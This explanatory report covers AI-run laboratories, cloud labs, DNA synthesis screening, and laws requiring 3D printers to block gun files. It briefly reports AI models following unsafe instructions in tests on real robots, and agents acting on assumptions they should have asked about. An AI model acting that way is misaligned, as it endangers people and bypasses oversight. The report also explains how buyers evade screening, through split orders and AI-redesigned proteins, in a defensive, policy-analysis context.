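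One experiment required a device that lights and stirs small vials, but the device had nothing to hold a vial in place after a robot put it there. The system designed a holder with three openings and a base to fit an empty slot in the device. It prepared the print file and made the holder on an ordinary desktop 3D printer. A robot arm then lifted the part off the printer, checked its position with a camera on its wrist, lowered it into the slot and pressed it down with a closed gripper. A second arm handed a vial to the first, which placed it in the new holder, and the device stirred the liquid properly for a minute.

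A small plastic holder is easy to make and much simpler than the circuit board from the University of Georgia's bench. The new developments are that the system itself found the gap the part was designed to fill, and that the finished part went straight into use. As in Georgia, the work used only equipment the laboratory already had, so no outside supplier saw the design.

People were more involved in the chemistry. In the main experiment, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. An operator told it which solutions were available, and people mixed them by hand and approved the plan. The system then sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot and moved the plate between instruments in 19 stages. On another platform, a person had to help set a needle's depth because the cameras couldn't show it. The system needs the user's approval before it learns by trial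 and error on real equipment, and an operator can stop the whole workflow at any time.

Approving a protocol does little good if the file can be changed afterwards. For the quantum dots, the system recorded a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the program it had checked in simulation, and the connection to the robot would reject any program with a different hash. Cloud laboratories could use the same method to make sure they run the protocol they reviewed.

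Bai and colleagues found it impractical for people to inspect the agents' work continuously, because the agents read documents and ran code too quickly. Some agents acted on assumptions they should have asked about. Others argued with each other for so long that a person had to step in. The researchers want the system to bring people the few decisions that need them, with enough background to judge. They also want physical limits that hold even if the model follows an unsafe instruction, as GPT-6 Astra and other models did in tests on real robots.

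The title overstates the physical work. The system can start from an empty room only in simulation, and the transport of samples between workstations and floors was also simulated. Claims about autonomous laboratories in general warrant caution. In 2023, a laboratory called the A-Lab reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

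### How many laboratories take outside customers?

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories range from a handful to a hundred, mostly because people count different things. In April 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published an overview of 15 cloud laboratories worldwide and discussed how the technology could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page.

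Sceptics reply that most of the 15 are private platforms, which a start-up or an independent scientist couldn't hire. By their count, only Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo were selling cloud laboratory services in early 2026. Emerald's contracts reportedly started above $250,000 a year. Each company had its own software, and a new customer needed long discussions with staff to get a protocol working. They argue that becoming a customer was more like starting a business relationship than opening an online account, and that someone with bad intentions would face awkward questions in the process.

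The smaller number is the right one for judging the risk from an unknown customer with a credit card, while the larger number matters more for insiders, a state that can pressure its own companies, or an AI agent that a laboratory's owner has already given access.

By late 2026, two companies clearly offered remote experiments to outside researchers. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transcend the LAB* advertises anything from a single experiment upwards, with accounts ranging from academic packages to whole facilities. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its Cloud Lab in March, with more than 70 instruments available through a web browser. Strateos may count as a third. It has run experiments for customers in its own laboratories, but it also builds private platforms for drug companies, according to The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science*. There are also specialised firms such as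 Arctoris, and Carnegie Mellon University has a laboratory that uses Emerald's system.

The sceptics are right about the number, but their point about long consultations is becoming weaker. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* describes an AI agent in Ginkgo's service that judges whether an experiment is feasible and estimates its cost. Staff used to settle these questions in conversation, so they may now have fewer chances to ask what an experiment is for. Ginkgo is starting with protocols it has already certified, which limits what customers can do for now.

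Access may widen further. NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) summarizes a bill in the US Congress that would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of cloud laboratories to give more researchers access to automated equipment. NSCEB is the commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security. In February 2026, Dobbs told a mailing list about a smaller developer who planned public tests of a cloud laboratory interface for both human and AI scientists (*Language and UX Design for Cloud Labs with James Baghurst*, 2026).

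### What the laboratories check

The software Ginkgo used to validate GPT-5's designs checked only whether they could run, not what they were for. The automatic tools that check circuit boards before manufacture have the same limitation.

Kleinbaum of Emerald told the National Academies workshop that the company vets both users and experiments to make sure the work is feasible, safe and free of biosecurity concerns. The workshop's summary gives no details of how Emerald does this or how often it turns anyone away, so outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works.

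Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some other providers have begun to screen the types of experiment customers request, partly in response to press coverage of the risks. To screen customers, a laboratory can ask for a business address and a university affiliation, but it may struggle to verify them. Customer screening would probably hinder a small group more than a government, since a covert state programme could order through a genuine national university.

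The providers adopted these checks voluntarily, and each decides how strict to be. Legal requirements apply at other points. In the United States, for example, separate rules cover the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and laboratories need a written plan for handling hazardous chemicals. Export controls and sanctions apply to many international customers. If an experiment needs new DNA, the company that makes it may screen the sequence. Someone whose experiment uses only common materials could pass all of these legal checks, leaving the provider's own review as the main safeguard.

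Brockmann and colleagues think that cloud laboratories could help mainly with developing and testing a weapon. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce an agent at military scale in one without being noticed. A weapon would still require materials, skills and a means of delivery that a cloud laboratory doesn't provide.

### Reading the whole protocol

Most laboratory work consists of a few ordinary actions, such as moving, warming, shaking and measuring liquids. Suppose a protocol mixes a protein with each of 80 chemicals, measures the glow in each well and selects the brightest. The customer could be looking for a medicine, improving a diagnostic test or doing something harmful. A reviewer who looks at each step alone sees 80 small transfers of liquid and a measurement. The reviewer can determine the purpose only by knowing what the protein is, what the glow measures and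 what happens to the selected chemical.

*Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype that reviews experiments in this way. The program converts protocols from several formats into a common one and maps how materials pass from step to step. Ten fixed rules then check for combinations that deserve attention, such as a biological material together with a step that multiplies it, or a shipment that contains a regulated material. A language model can also read the whole protocol and give its own rating. The program then routes the protocol to automatic clearance, a request for more information, or a human reviewer.

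The prototype shows that software can organise a protocol for this kind of review, but it provides almost no evidence that the software catches dangerous experiments. Gault supplied eight example protocols, and the automated test checks only that each one produces a report, not whether the report is right. Harmless protocols that contain alarming words may set off false alarms, and the program can miss a danger if the customer leaves out details of the materials. The language model's rating can also replace the final score, although the findings from the fixed rules stay visible.

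Even a good reader of whole protocols would miss a purpose that spans several of them. GPT-5's work took six rounds, and nobody could have told from a single plate that the aim was to cut costs. A laboratory would need to compare each order with the customer's earlier ones and ask at the start for the goal of the whole series. This would also make better use of a reviewer's time, because nobody could think carefully about 200 new mixtures a day, but a person could read one statement of purpose, approve a list of ingredients and look again whenever the list changes. If a customer divides the series between two laboratories, however, neither has the full history. Makers of physical parts have the same problem with split orders.

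### When the experiment crosses a border

A researcher in Germany might use a cloud laboratory in the United States whose software runs on a server in a third country. Export controls may apply to several parts of the experiment, even if nothing is shipped across a border.

Much of the law here follows lists agreed by the Australia Group, an informal body of 43 participants that coordinates controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. The lists cover goods, software and "technology", which means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect it will go to a weapons programme. Brockmann and colleagues examine how these rules might apply at each stage.

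| What moves | When it might need a licence | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Samples sent to the laboratory | The material is on a list, or someone suspects a weapons use | Little, since this is an ordinary export of goods |
| The protocol | It contains information required for a weapon | Ordinary instructions are unlikely to qualify |
| Access to the laboratory's software | The software is on a control list | Countries disagree on whether online access is an export |
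| Help from the laboratory's staff | The help counts as technical assistance | It is unclear whether an automated service counts too |
| Results sent to the customer | The data is controlled technology | Early results may be exempt as basic research |
| Products shipped back | The product is on a list, or someone suspects a weapons use | Little, as with the samples |

Controls are clearest for physical shipments and weakest for data, and a cloud laboratory can do much of its work while exchanging only data with the customer. If the laboratory supplies the materials and the customer wants only the results, customs officers have nothing to inspect. If the researcher, the server and the robots are all in the same country, there is generally no export to license.

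A cloud laboratory keeps better records than an ordinary one because its software logs every action and measurement. After an illegal transfer, investigators could use these logs to reconstruct what happened. Proving a crime may still be hard, since many countries require evidence that the exporter intended to break the rules, and an automated run may involve nobody after the initial instructions. If an AI agent wrote those instructions too, proving intent would be even harder. The logs would show what the agent ordered, but prosecutors would also need to know what its user had asked for, and a different company in another country may hold that record.

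## What has DNA synthesis screening taught about checking orders?

DNA synthesis screening is the longest-running attempt to check what a fabrication service makes. Companies that make DNA to order began screening orders and customers in the late 2000s. Their checks work well when an order resembles a known dangerous sequence, but less well when the design is new or the customer splits the order among several suppliers.

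A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence, which lists the chemical units (nucleotides) along a strand of DNA, and the company builds the strand and ships it. Vaccine and drug developers depend on this service, but it could also supply part of a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly vetting the buyer. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promoted a shared screening protocol, partly so that a customer turned away by one company couldn't just go to another.

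### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first runs the ordered sequence through screening software, which finds the closest match in a large database (*Beyond sequence similarity*). If the match is a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. Otherwise the order can go ahead. Most sequences of concern come from organisms that governments already regulate. The Washington think tank CSIS counted 63 pathogens and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 when export-controlled items are included (*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*).

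The database includes harmless organisms because they share many ordinary genes with dangerous ones. False alarms are still common. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the best-known matching program, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern.

Recent standards agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier should also establish that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence. Under the UK's guidance, suppliers may have to ask for proof that the customer is legally allowed to have the sequence, and they should ask customers to update their details every 18 months (*The evolution of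 the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

This arrangement saves work because staff investigate only a small share of orders in depth. It also makes the customer check depend heavily on the software. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the supplier confirms the buyer's name but doesn't ask what the DNA is for.

Suppliers can run screening software themselves or hire a specialist company to do it. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, they are expected to refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate, while the government investigates whether someone meant harm. Not all suppliers do this reliably. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order from a fictitious organisation.

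### Which rules are binding

The first US government guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. Under the White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, as a condition of their funding. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

President Trump withdrew the earlier order that the framework was based on. In May 2025 he issued a new one giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted screening to cover research without federal money, which includes an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

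The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and still covers only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, sets out its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers selling to federally funded researchers must pass every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified. These suppliers also have to check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to evade their checks. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

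A researcher who violates the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. It is less certain that NIST can do its part, because its duties depend on available funding and, as Stanford's Drew Endy has pointed out, it has a lot to do in a short time, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
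|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | The November 2026 policy replaced it | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| US executive order of May 2025 | Led to the November 2026 policy | Federal agencies |
| US policy of November 2026 | Phasing in, with full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Not yet law | Would bind DNA suppliers whoever their customers are |
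| UK guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Addresses all suppliers and users |
| EU Biotech Act | A proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 | Would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Export controls | In force in more than 50 countries | Suppliers that ship abroad |

Most countries rely mainly on export control law for enforcement. It penalises suppliers for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence, so it does little about domestic orders. The EU proposal is much stronger and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

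Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the US bill early in 2026. It would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026)). The House has its own version, H.R. 10197. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine the two.

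A screening law covering the whole US market would also affect foreign companies. American customers buy about 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium.

### Microsoft's test with redesigned proteins

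DNA often carries the instructions for a protein, and AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its shape nearly the same. Since shape largely determines what a protein does, a redesigned toxin might remain toxic while software that compares sequences fails to recognize it. Researchers led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann tested this possibility in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in 2025.

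The team used AI tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, such as toxins and viral proteins. Computer predictions of structure indicated which versions were more likely to work. The team then ran the sequences through four screening tools that DNA suppliers use. Harmless proteins, redesigned in the same way, served as a control, because a tool that flagged every unusual sequence would be useless.

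*Red-teaming as an imperative* reports that AI-generated versions of certain proteins got past at least one screening tool in every case before the software was updated. The updated software flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* compares the process to cybersecurity, where researchers tell the affected companies about a weakness and give them a chance to repair it.

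The test could not show whether any of the redesigned proteins, including the 3% that escaped detection, would have been dangerous, because predicted structure is only indirect evidence of function. A later laboratory study investigated this using harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, take some reassurance from it because the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both keep working and differ enough to escape the updated software. The 2025 test also examined software, not suppliers, so its 97% figure doesn't apply to a company that doesn't screen or hasn't installed the update.

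Wittmann and colleagues then tested whether the updated tools could recognise redesigned sequences in pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 fragments and scored the tools with a measure called Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, *FN* the number it misses, *TN* the number of harmless sequences it clears, and *FP* the number it flags by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A tool that correctly classifies 90 of 100 dangerous sequences and 90 of 100 harmless ones scores 0.8, and one that correctly classifies 75 of each scores 0.5. The four tools' scores on short fragments fell roughly between those two values.

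Two of the tools handled fragments well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. But the researchers mainly chose sequences that at least three of the four tools could recognise whole. They also gave each tool all the fragments of a sequence as one order, and counted the sequence as caught if the tool flagged any fragment. The results are therefore good evidence of how the tools perform when one supplier receives all the fragments, but weak evidence about sequences that the tools miss even when whole.

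Wittmann and colleagues expect sequence matching to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does regardless of what it resembles, but say none is ready for use. CSIS likewise says that screening against the official list of 63 dangerous agents works only until someone designs a new one.

AI tools can also mark their designs when they make them. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept, puts a watermark in AI-generated proteins without harming their function (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). A supplier that found the mark would know an AI tool had produced the design. A missing mark would prove little, since a person with bad intentions could choose a tool that doesn't add one.

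### Split orders and shared alarms

A buyer can evade screening by splitting an order among several suppliers, even if each supplier's software would detect the whole sequence. Each supplier sees only a short piece, which is harder to identify because it is more likely to also occur in harmless DNA. The order also looks normal because scientists routinely buy large numbers of short strands.

A made-up example shows how much information is lost. Suppose a restricted item of any kind consists of 20 pieces, and a supplier has a 20% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. A supplier that receives all 20 will recognise at least one with a probability of

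1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

If five suppliers receive four pieces each, the chance that any one supplier notices a suspicious piece is only 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The chance that at least one of the five does is still 99%. But a supplier with one doubtful piece and three ordinary ones may dismiss it as a false alarm, and the other four suppliers will never hear about it.

Suppliers therefore need to share reports of suspicious orders, even if they don't share their customers' designs. The new US policy partly does this, because verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An official with three weak reports about the same customer could see a pattern that no single supplier could. Kevin Esvelt of MIT supports the policy but thinks it still leaves room for split orders, according to 王. Reports help only if the suppliers involved are covered and at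 least one of them flags a piece. A central service that screened everyone's orders together would be more thorough, but it would also hold a great deal of confidential research.

### Machines in the customer's own laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of sending sequences to a supplier, so the DNA is made without the supplier's checks. An AI agent that controlled the machine could make DNA without placing an order, much as the Toronto and Amsterdam system printed its own vial holder.

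The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build screening into these machines (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security). The stricter November 2026 policy requires the machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This restores an outside check on each job, so the decision doesn't rest with the machine's owner or the agent running it.

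According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that the rule applies only to new machines. Laboratories already own many older ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it, so older machines will remain outside the rule until their owners replace them. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and no synthesis rule covers those.

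### Honest suppliers pay for the checks

Suppliers that screen orders pay for software and staff time, and they sometimes lose a sale. Competitors that skip screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and according to the new policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with such firms. This helps explain why major US suppliers support a law that would apply to the whole market. Under the current policy, a company with only private customers still has little reason to screen.

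A law could create a different unfairness, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could protect large companies from competition. They recommend public standards and a bigger market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy good screening instead of building their own.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers and benchtop manufacturers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out this target and also says that 90% of suppliers should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even then, a malicious buyer would need to find only one company that doesn't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave people unsure which suppliers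 might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for honest customers and outside researchers to tell which companies are careful.

### Why machine parts are harder to screen

When DNA suppliers began screening orders, governments already regulated particular pathogens and toxins, so software could compare each order with their sequences. Machine shops have no agreed list of dangerous shapes, and it would be difficult to write one. A steel tube might belong in a bicycle, a pump or a weapon, and a gear's use is even harder to infer, because much of a part's danger depends on the other parts it will join.

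Similarity is also harder to measure between shapes than between DNA sequences, which software can line up and compare unit by unit. Two machine parts can look quite different and do the same job, or look almost identical and do different jobs. The plate without its screw holes, for example, still scored about 0.99 for overlap.

False alarms would then become a serious problem. Suppose a parts maker receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and its software flags nine of those and 1% of the rest. Staff would have to investigate about 1,009 orders, more than 99% of them harmless. DNA suppliers get false alarms too, but their customers are mostly drug companies, universities and contract research firms, which can often show what they are working on and what they are permitted to handle. A parts maker's customers include farmers, hobbyists and people repairing washing machines, few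 of whom could produce a document proving what a part is for.

Some of the methods don't depend on a list of dangerous items. A machine shop could verify its customers, keep records for eight years and report suspicious orders to a central office, as DNA suppliers will have to do for federally funded work. Its staff would still need a way to decide which orders were suspicious.

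## Can a 3D printer recognise a gun part and refuse to print it?

Software could easily recognise an exact copy of a known gun file, and software that compares shapes might recognise altered copies too. Nobody seems to have published a test of such software on ordinary print jobs, so its accuracy is unknown. New York and California both passed laws in 2026 that could make such checks compulsory, but under each law experts must first decide whether the technology works.

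Guns are a natural place to start screening shapes because US law already defines a firearm and several of its components, and states can collect the printable gun designs that people share online. The screening laws rely on blueprint detection software, which compares a print file with known weapon designs and rejects close matches.

### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. According to *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026), it differs from earlier gun laws because it targets the equipment rather than the people who use it. Once the main rule takes effect, nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology", which must hold every print job until a detection program has checked and cleared the file.

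The printer must refuse to print whole firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and receivers (the body of a gun, which federal law treats as a firearm in its own right), and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also counts computer-controlled machines that cut material away, such as milling machines, as printers.

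The statute sets no minimum accuracy for the detection. Two state agencies and the State University of New York must convene a working group within 90 days of the law taking effect, with experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, firearms and product safety. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards. The Division of Criminal Justice Services then has nine months to write the rules, and the ban on sales begins a year later. If each step takes the full time allowed, the process will last three years and the ban will begin in 2029.

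The working group can also halt the process by reporting that blocking technology is not technologically feasible. The division then doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides otherwise. The statute sets no date for the group to reconsider and doesn't define "feasible". Depending on its members, the group might call a crude check feasible because any printer could run it, or reject a much better one because it blocks too many harmless jobs.

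The division may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers and software developers. Such a library would be useful to criminals too, so the division has to guard against leaks and misuse.

Enforcement is fairly mild under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). The attorney general can seek a court order against a seller, and anyone harmed by the sale can sue. A gun company that breaks the rule faces a penalty of $5,000 per product. A buyer who holds both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get an unrestricted printer after the attorney general confirms that both are valid.

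### What happened to California's bill

California's AB 2047 was originally stricter. The version that passed the state Assembly on 26 May 2026, by 58 votes to 19, required the state's Department of Justice to set standards itself and gave manufacturers deadlines to comply. As it stood in June, the bill would have banned the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology starting in December 2029, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It would also have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns.

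Amendments on 17 August removed most of this. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reports that the bill lost its detailed requirements for detection, the state's list of approved printers, the $25,000 penalty and an exemption for industrial machines. Under the new version, ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards, would act first. The official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that this version had no ban on sales, but that lawmakers restored one on 28 August. Both houses passed the bill three days later, and the governor approved it on 26 September.

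Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM has published one that shows the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules. The ban on sales starts a year after that. If ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban would probably never begin.

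Legislative staff heard in June that ASTM would publish its standard a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, if the department used all the time it is allowed, the ban would start around mid-2031, well after New York's.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the technical standard | A working group that state bodies convene | ASTM International |
| Who writes the binding rules | Division of Criminal Justice Services | Department of Justice |
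| Which machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| What could stop the ban | The working group finds the technology infeasible | ASTM publishes no standard by July 2029, or one that does not show feasibility |
| When the ban on sales starts | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| Who is exempt | Holders of both gun licences, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

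Supporters and the press have described the California law as slightly narrower than it is. *Leading the Way*, by Moms Demand Action, one of the groups behind the bill, presents it as a law about future sales of consumer printers, but the text has no exemption for industrial ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt. Owners can keep them, but the text makes no exception for selling a used printer after the ban begins. The department can add exceptions, and may well do so for industrial and used printers.

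Kerry Stevenson, who runs the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, speculates that legislators knew the idea wouldn't work and passed the decision to ASTM to avoid voting against a gun-control bill. But a technical body is a sensible place to settle a technical question, provided it tests detection software and doesn't just describe it.

Washington State lawmakers proposed requiring blocking software before New York did, according to Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*, but New York was the first state to enact the requirement. Other states mostly regulate the gun or its maker. According to a count by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, cited by Lieb, eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them.

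### How many guns come from printers?

Police in the United States are finding many more homemade guns, but the best national figures don't show how many were 3D printed. According to Lieb, federal authorities received reports of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These totals also include guns assembled from kits or cut from metal.

California's figures have the same problem. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), police in the state recovered three untraceable "ghost guns" in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of all reported crime guns. Recoveries then fell by 23% in two years. In 2022, California restricted the parts in gun kits, so the fall may be mostly in kit guns, and printed guns could have become more common over the same period.

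Everytown, which sponsored AB 2047, counts printed guns separately and reports that recoveries rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. That percentage alone doesn't show how many guns were recovered, since a rise from 10 to 110 would give the same figure as one from 1,000 to 11,000.

Individual cases are easier to interpret, though some are less relevant than they seem. In February 2026, officers arrested a San Jose teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. In Santa Rosa, police seized three printers and 167 guns, 150 of which had obliterated serial numbers. A printed gun doesn't normally have a serial number to remove, so most of those 150 probably came from a factory. The bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited the Santa Rosa seizure as evidence of the threat from printing.

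Desktop printers rarely make a whole working gun. They make some of the parts, and the rest usually come from elsewhere. A block on printing could therefore disrupt one step in making a gun, and a check on the seller of another part could disrupt a different step.

### Three ways to recognise a design

The simplest method is to look for exact copies. Software calculates the print file's digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known gun files. This takes almost no computing power and practically never flags a harmless file. But any change to the file, even one that doesn't affect the object, produces a different fingerprint. The June version of AB 2047 also required software to catch modified versions of common gun files, so fingerprints alone would not have satisfied it.

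Comparing shapes is more flexible. A program might measure an object's proportions, volume, and the size and spacing of its holes, and look for objects in the library with similar measurements. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared this to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph (Lieb). The program calculates a similarity score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for blocking a print. A lower threshold catches more altered gun designs but also blocks more pipes, brackets and toys.

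The third method is to analyse the machine instructions, usually G-code. The same part can produce very different instructions if the user turns it on its side, prints it more finely, fills it with a different pattern or puts other objects on the same plate. The software would have to reconstruct the shape from the nozzle's path and then compare it with the library.

The place where the check runs matters too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes several arrangements that the June version of the bill would have allowed:

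- **In the printer's own software, or firmware.** Every job passes through the printer, so this is hard to avoid by accident, but most printers have small processors and see only the machine instructions.
- **In the preparation software.** The slicer checks the shape before producing any instructions. The printer then has to reject instructions from any other program, or the check would be optional.
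- **By a "handshake".** The printer could accept files from several programs, as long as each proves that an approved check has cleared the file. The Toronto and Amsterdam laboratory did something similar for its robot's programs.

Any of these could send the file to a server for comparison. A server has more computing power and an up-to-date library, but it receives a copy of whatever the customer is making.

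### Unknown accuracy and rare crimes

Supporters say the technology is ready. "Geometric search is mature, it's deployed," said Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops it, in Lieb's article. Manufacturers already use such software to find similar parts in their catalogues, which is good evidence that computers can compare shapes quickly but much weaker evidence that printers could use it to block gun parts. An engineer searching a catalogue can ignore a bad match, but a printer would refuse to print a harmless part.

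No company or campaign group on either side seems to have published a measured accuracy for gun detection. Staff for the California Senate Committee on Public Safety looked for existing performance standards and found none. They expected any system to block some harmless print jobs and let some gun parts through. The bill's June version required the Department of Justice to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, but barred it from demanding perfect detection. The final law leaves those rates to ASTM and the department.

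Even very good software would raise mostly false alarms, because so few people print guns. Suppose printer owners start 10 million jobs, of which 100 are prohibited. The software catches 99% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

prohibited jobs caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless jobs flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. The figure of 100 prohibited jobs is invented, but most alarms would be false even if the number were much higher. With 10,000 prohibited jobs, the software would catch 9,900 and flag about 99,900 harmless jobs, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false.

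For half of the alarms in the first example to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in 100,000. Exact matching could easily meet that standard, but nobody has shown that shape comparison, the method that catches altered designs, can do so.

The calculation treats each job as a separate test, but many people print the same popular designs. If the software mistakes a common wall hook for a gun part, a manufacturer can clear that hook once and remove thousands of false alarms. The manufacturer can't do this for a part that a customer has just designed. Misses also repeat, because a gun file that gets past the software once will get past it for everyone who downloads it.

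The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. A DNA supplier's staff can ask a customer about a flagged order, and most customers can answer. A home printer has no staff, so if it refuses to print a pipe fitting, the owner needs someone to appeal to, and 100,000 appeals would require a large office. If there is no appeal, owners whose printers sometimes fail for no visible reason will look for a way to turn the check off. If the printer reports alarms to the police instead of just refusing, the police would receive about 1,000 reports for every real one.

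### The case against blocking

Opponents of AB 2047 included the National Rifle Association, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, repair groups, community workshops and several aerospace companies. These groups rarely agree about guns, and they opposed the bill for different reasons.

Security experts object that a printer is a general-purpose machine. It follows instructions about where to put plastic, and no physical feature separates the instructions for a gun part from those for a bracket. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) compares blocking software to the digital locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying. Those locks are also meant to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one particular thing, and skilled users have repeatedly defeated them.

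A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that people would need little skill to alter a design, modify a printer or build one from common components. Even Bill Decker, whose Association of 3D Printing supports both states' laws, told Lieb that blocking is "not going to work" and called it a political statement.

Fabbaloo objects that a printer can't tell a replica from a weapon, or a gun barrel from a tube, because the difference lies in how the owner means to use it. The argument works well for tubes but less well for parts with only one realistic use. Purpose also matters less in California, where nobody may print a gun without a state manufacturing licence. In many other states, an adult who can legally own a gun can also legally make one.

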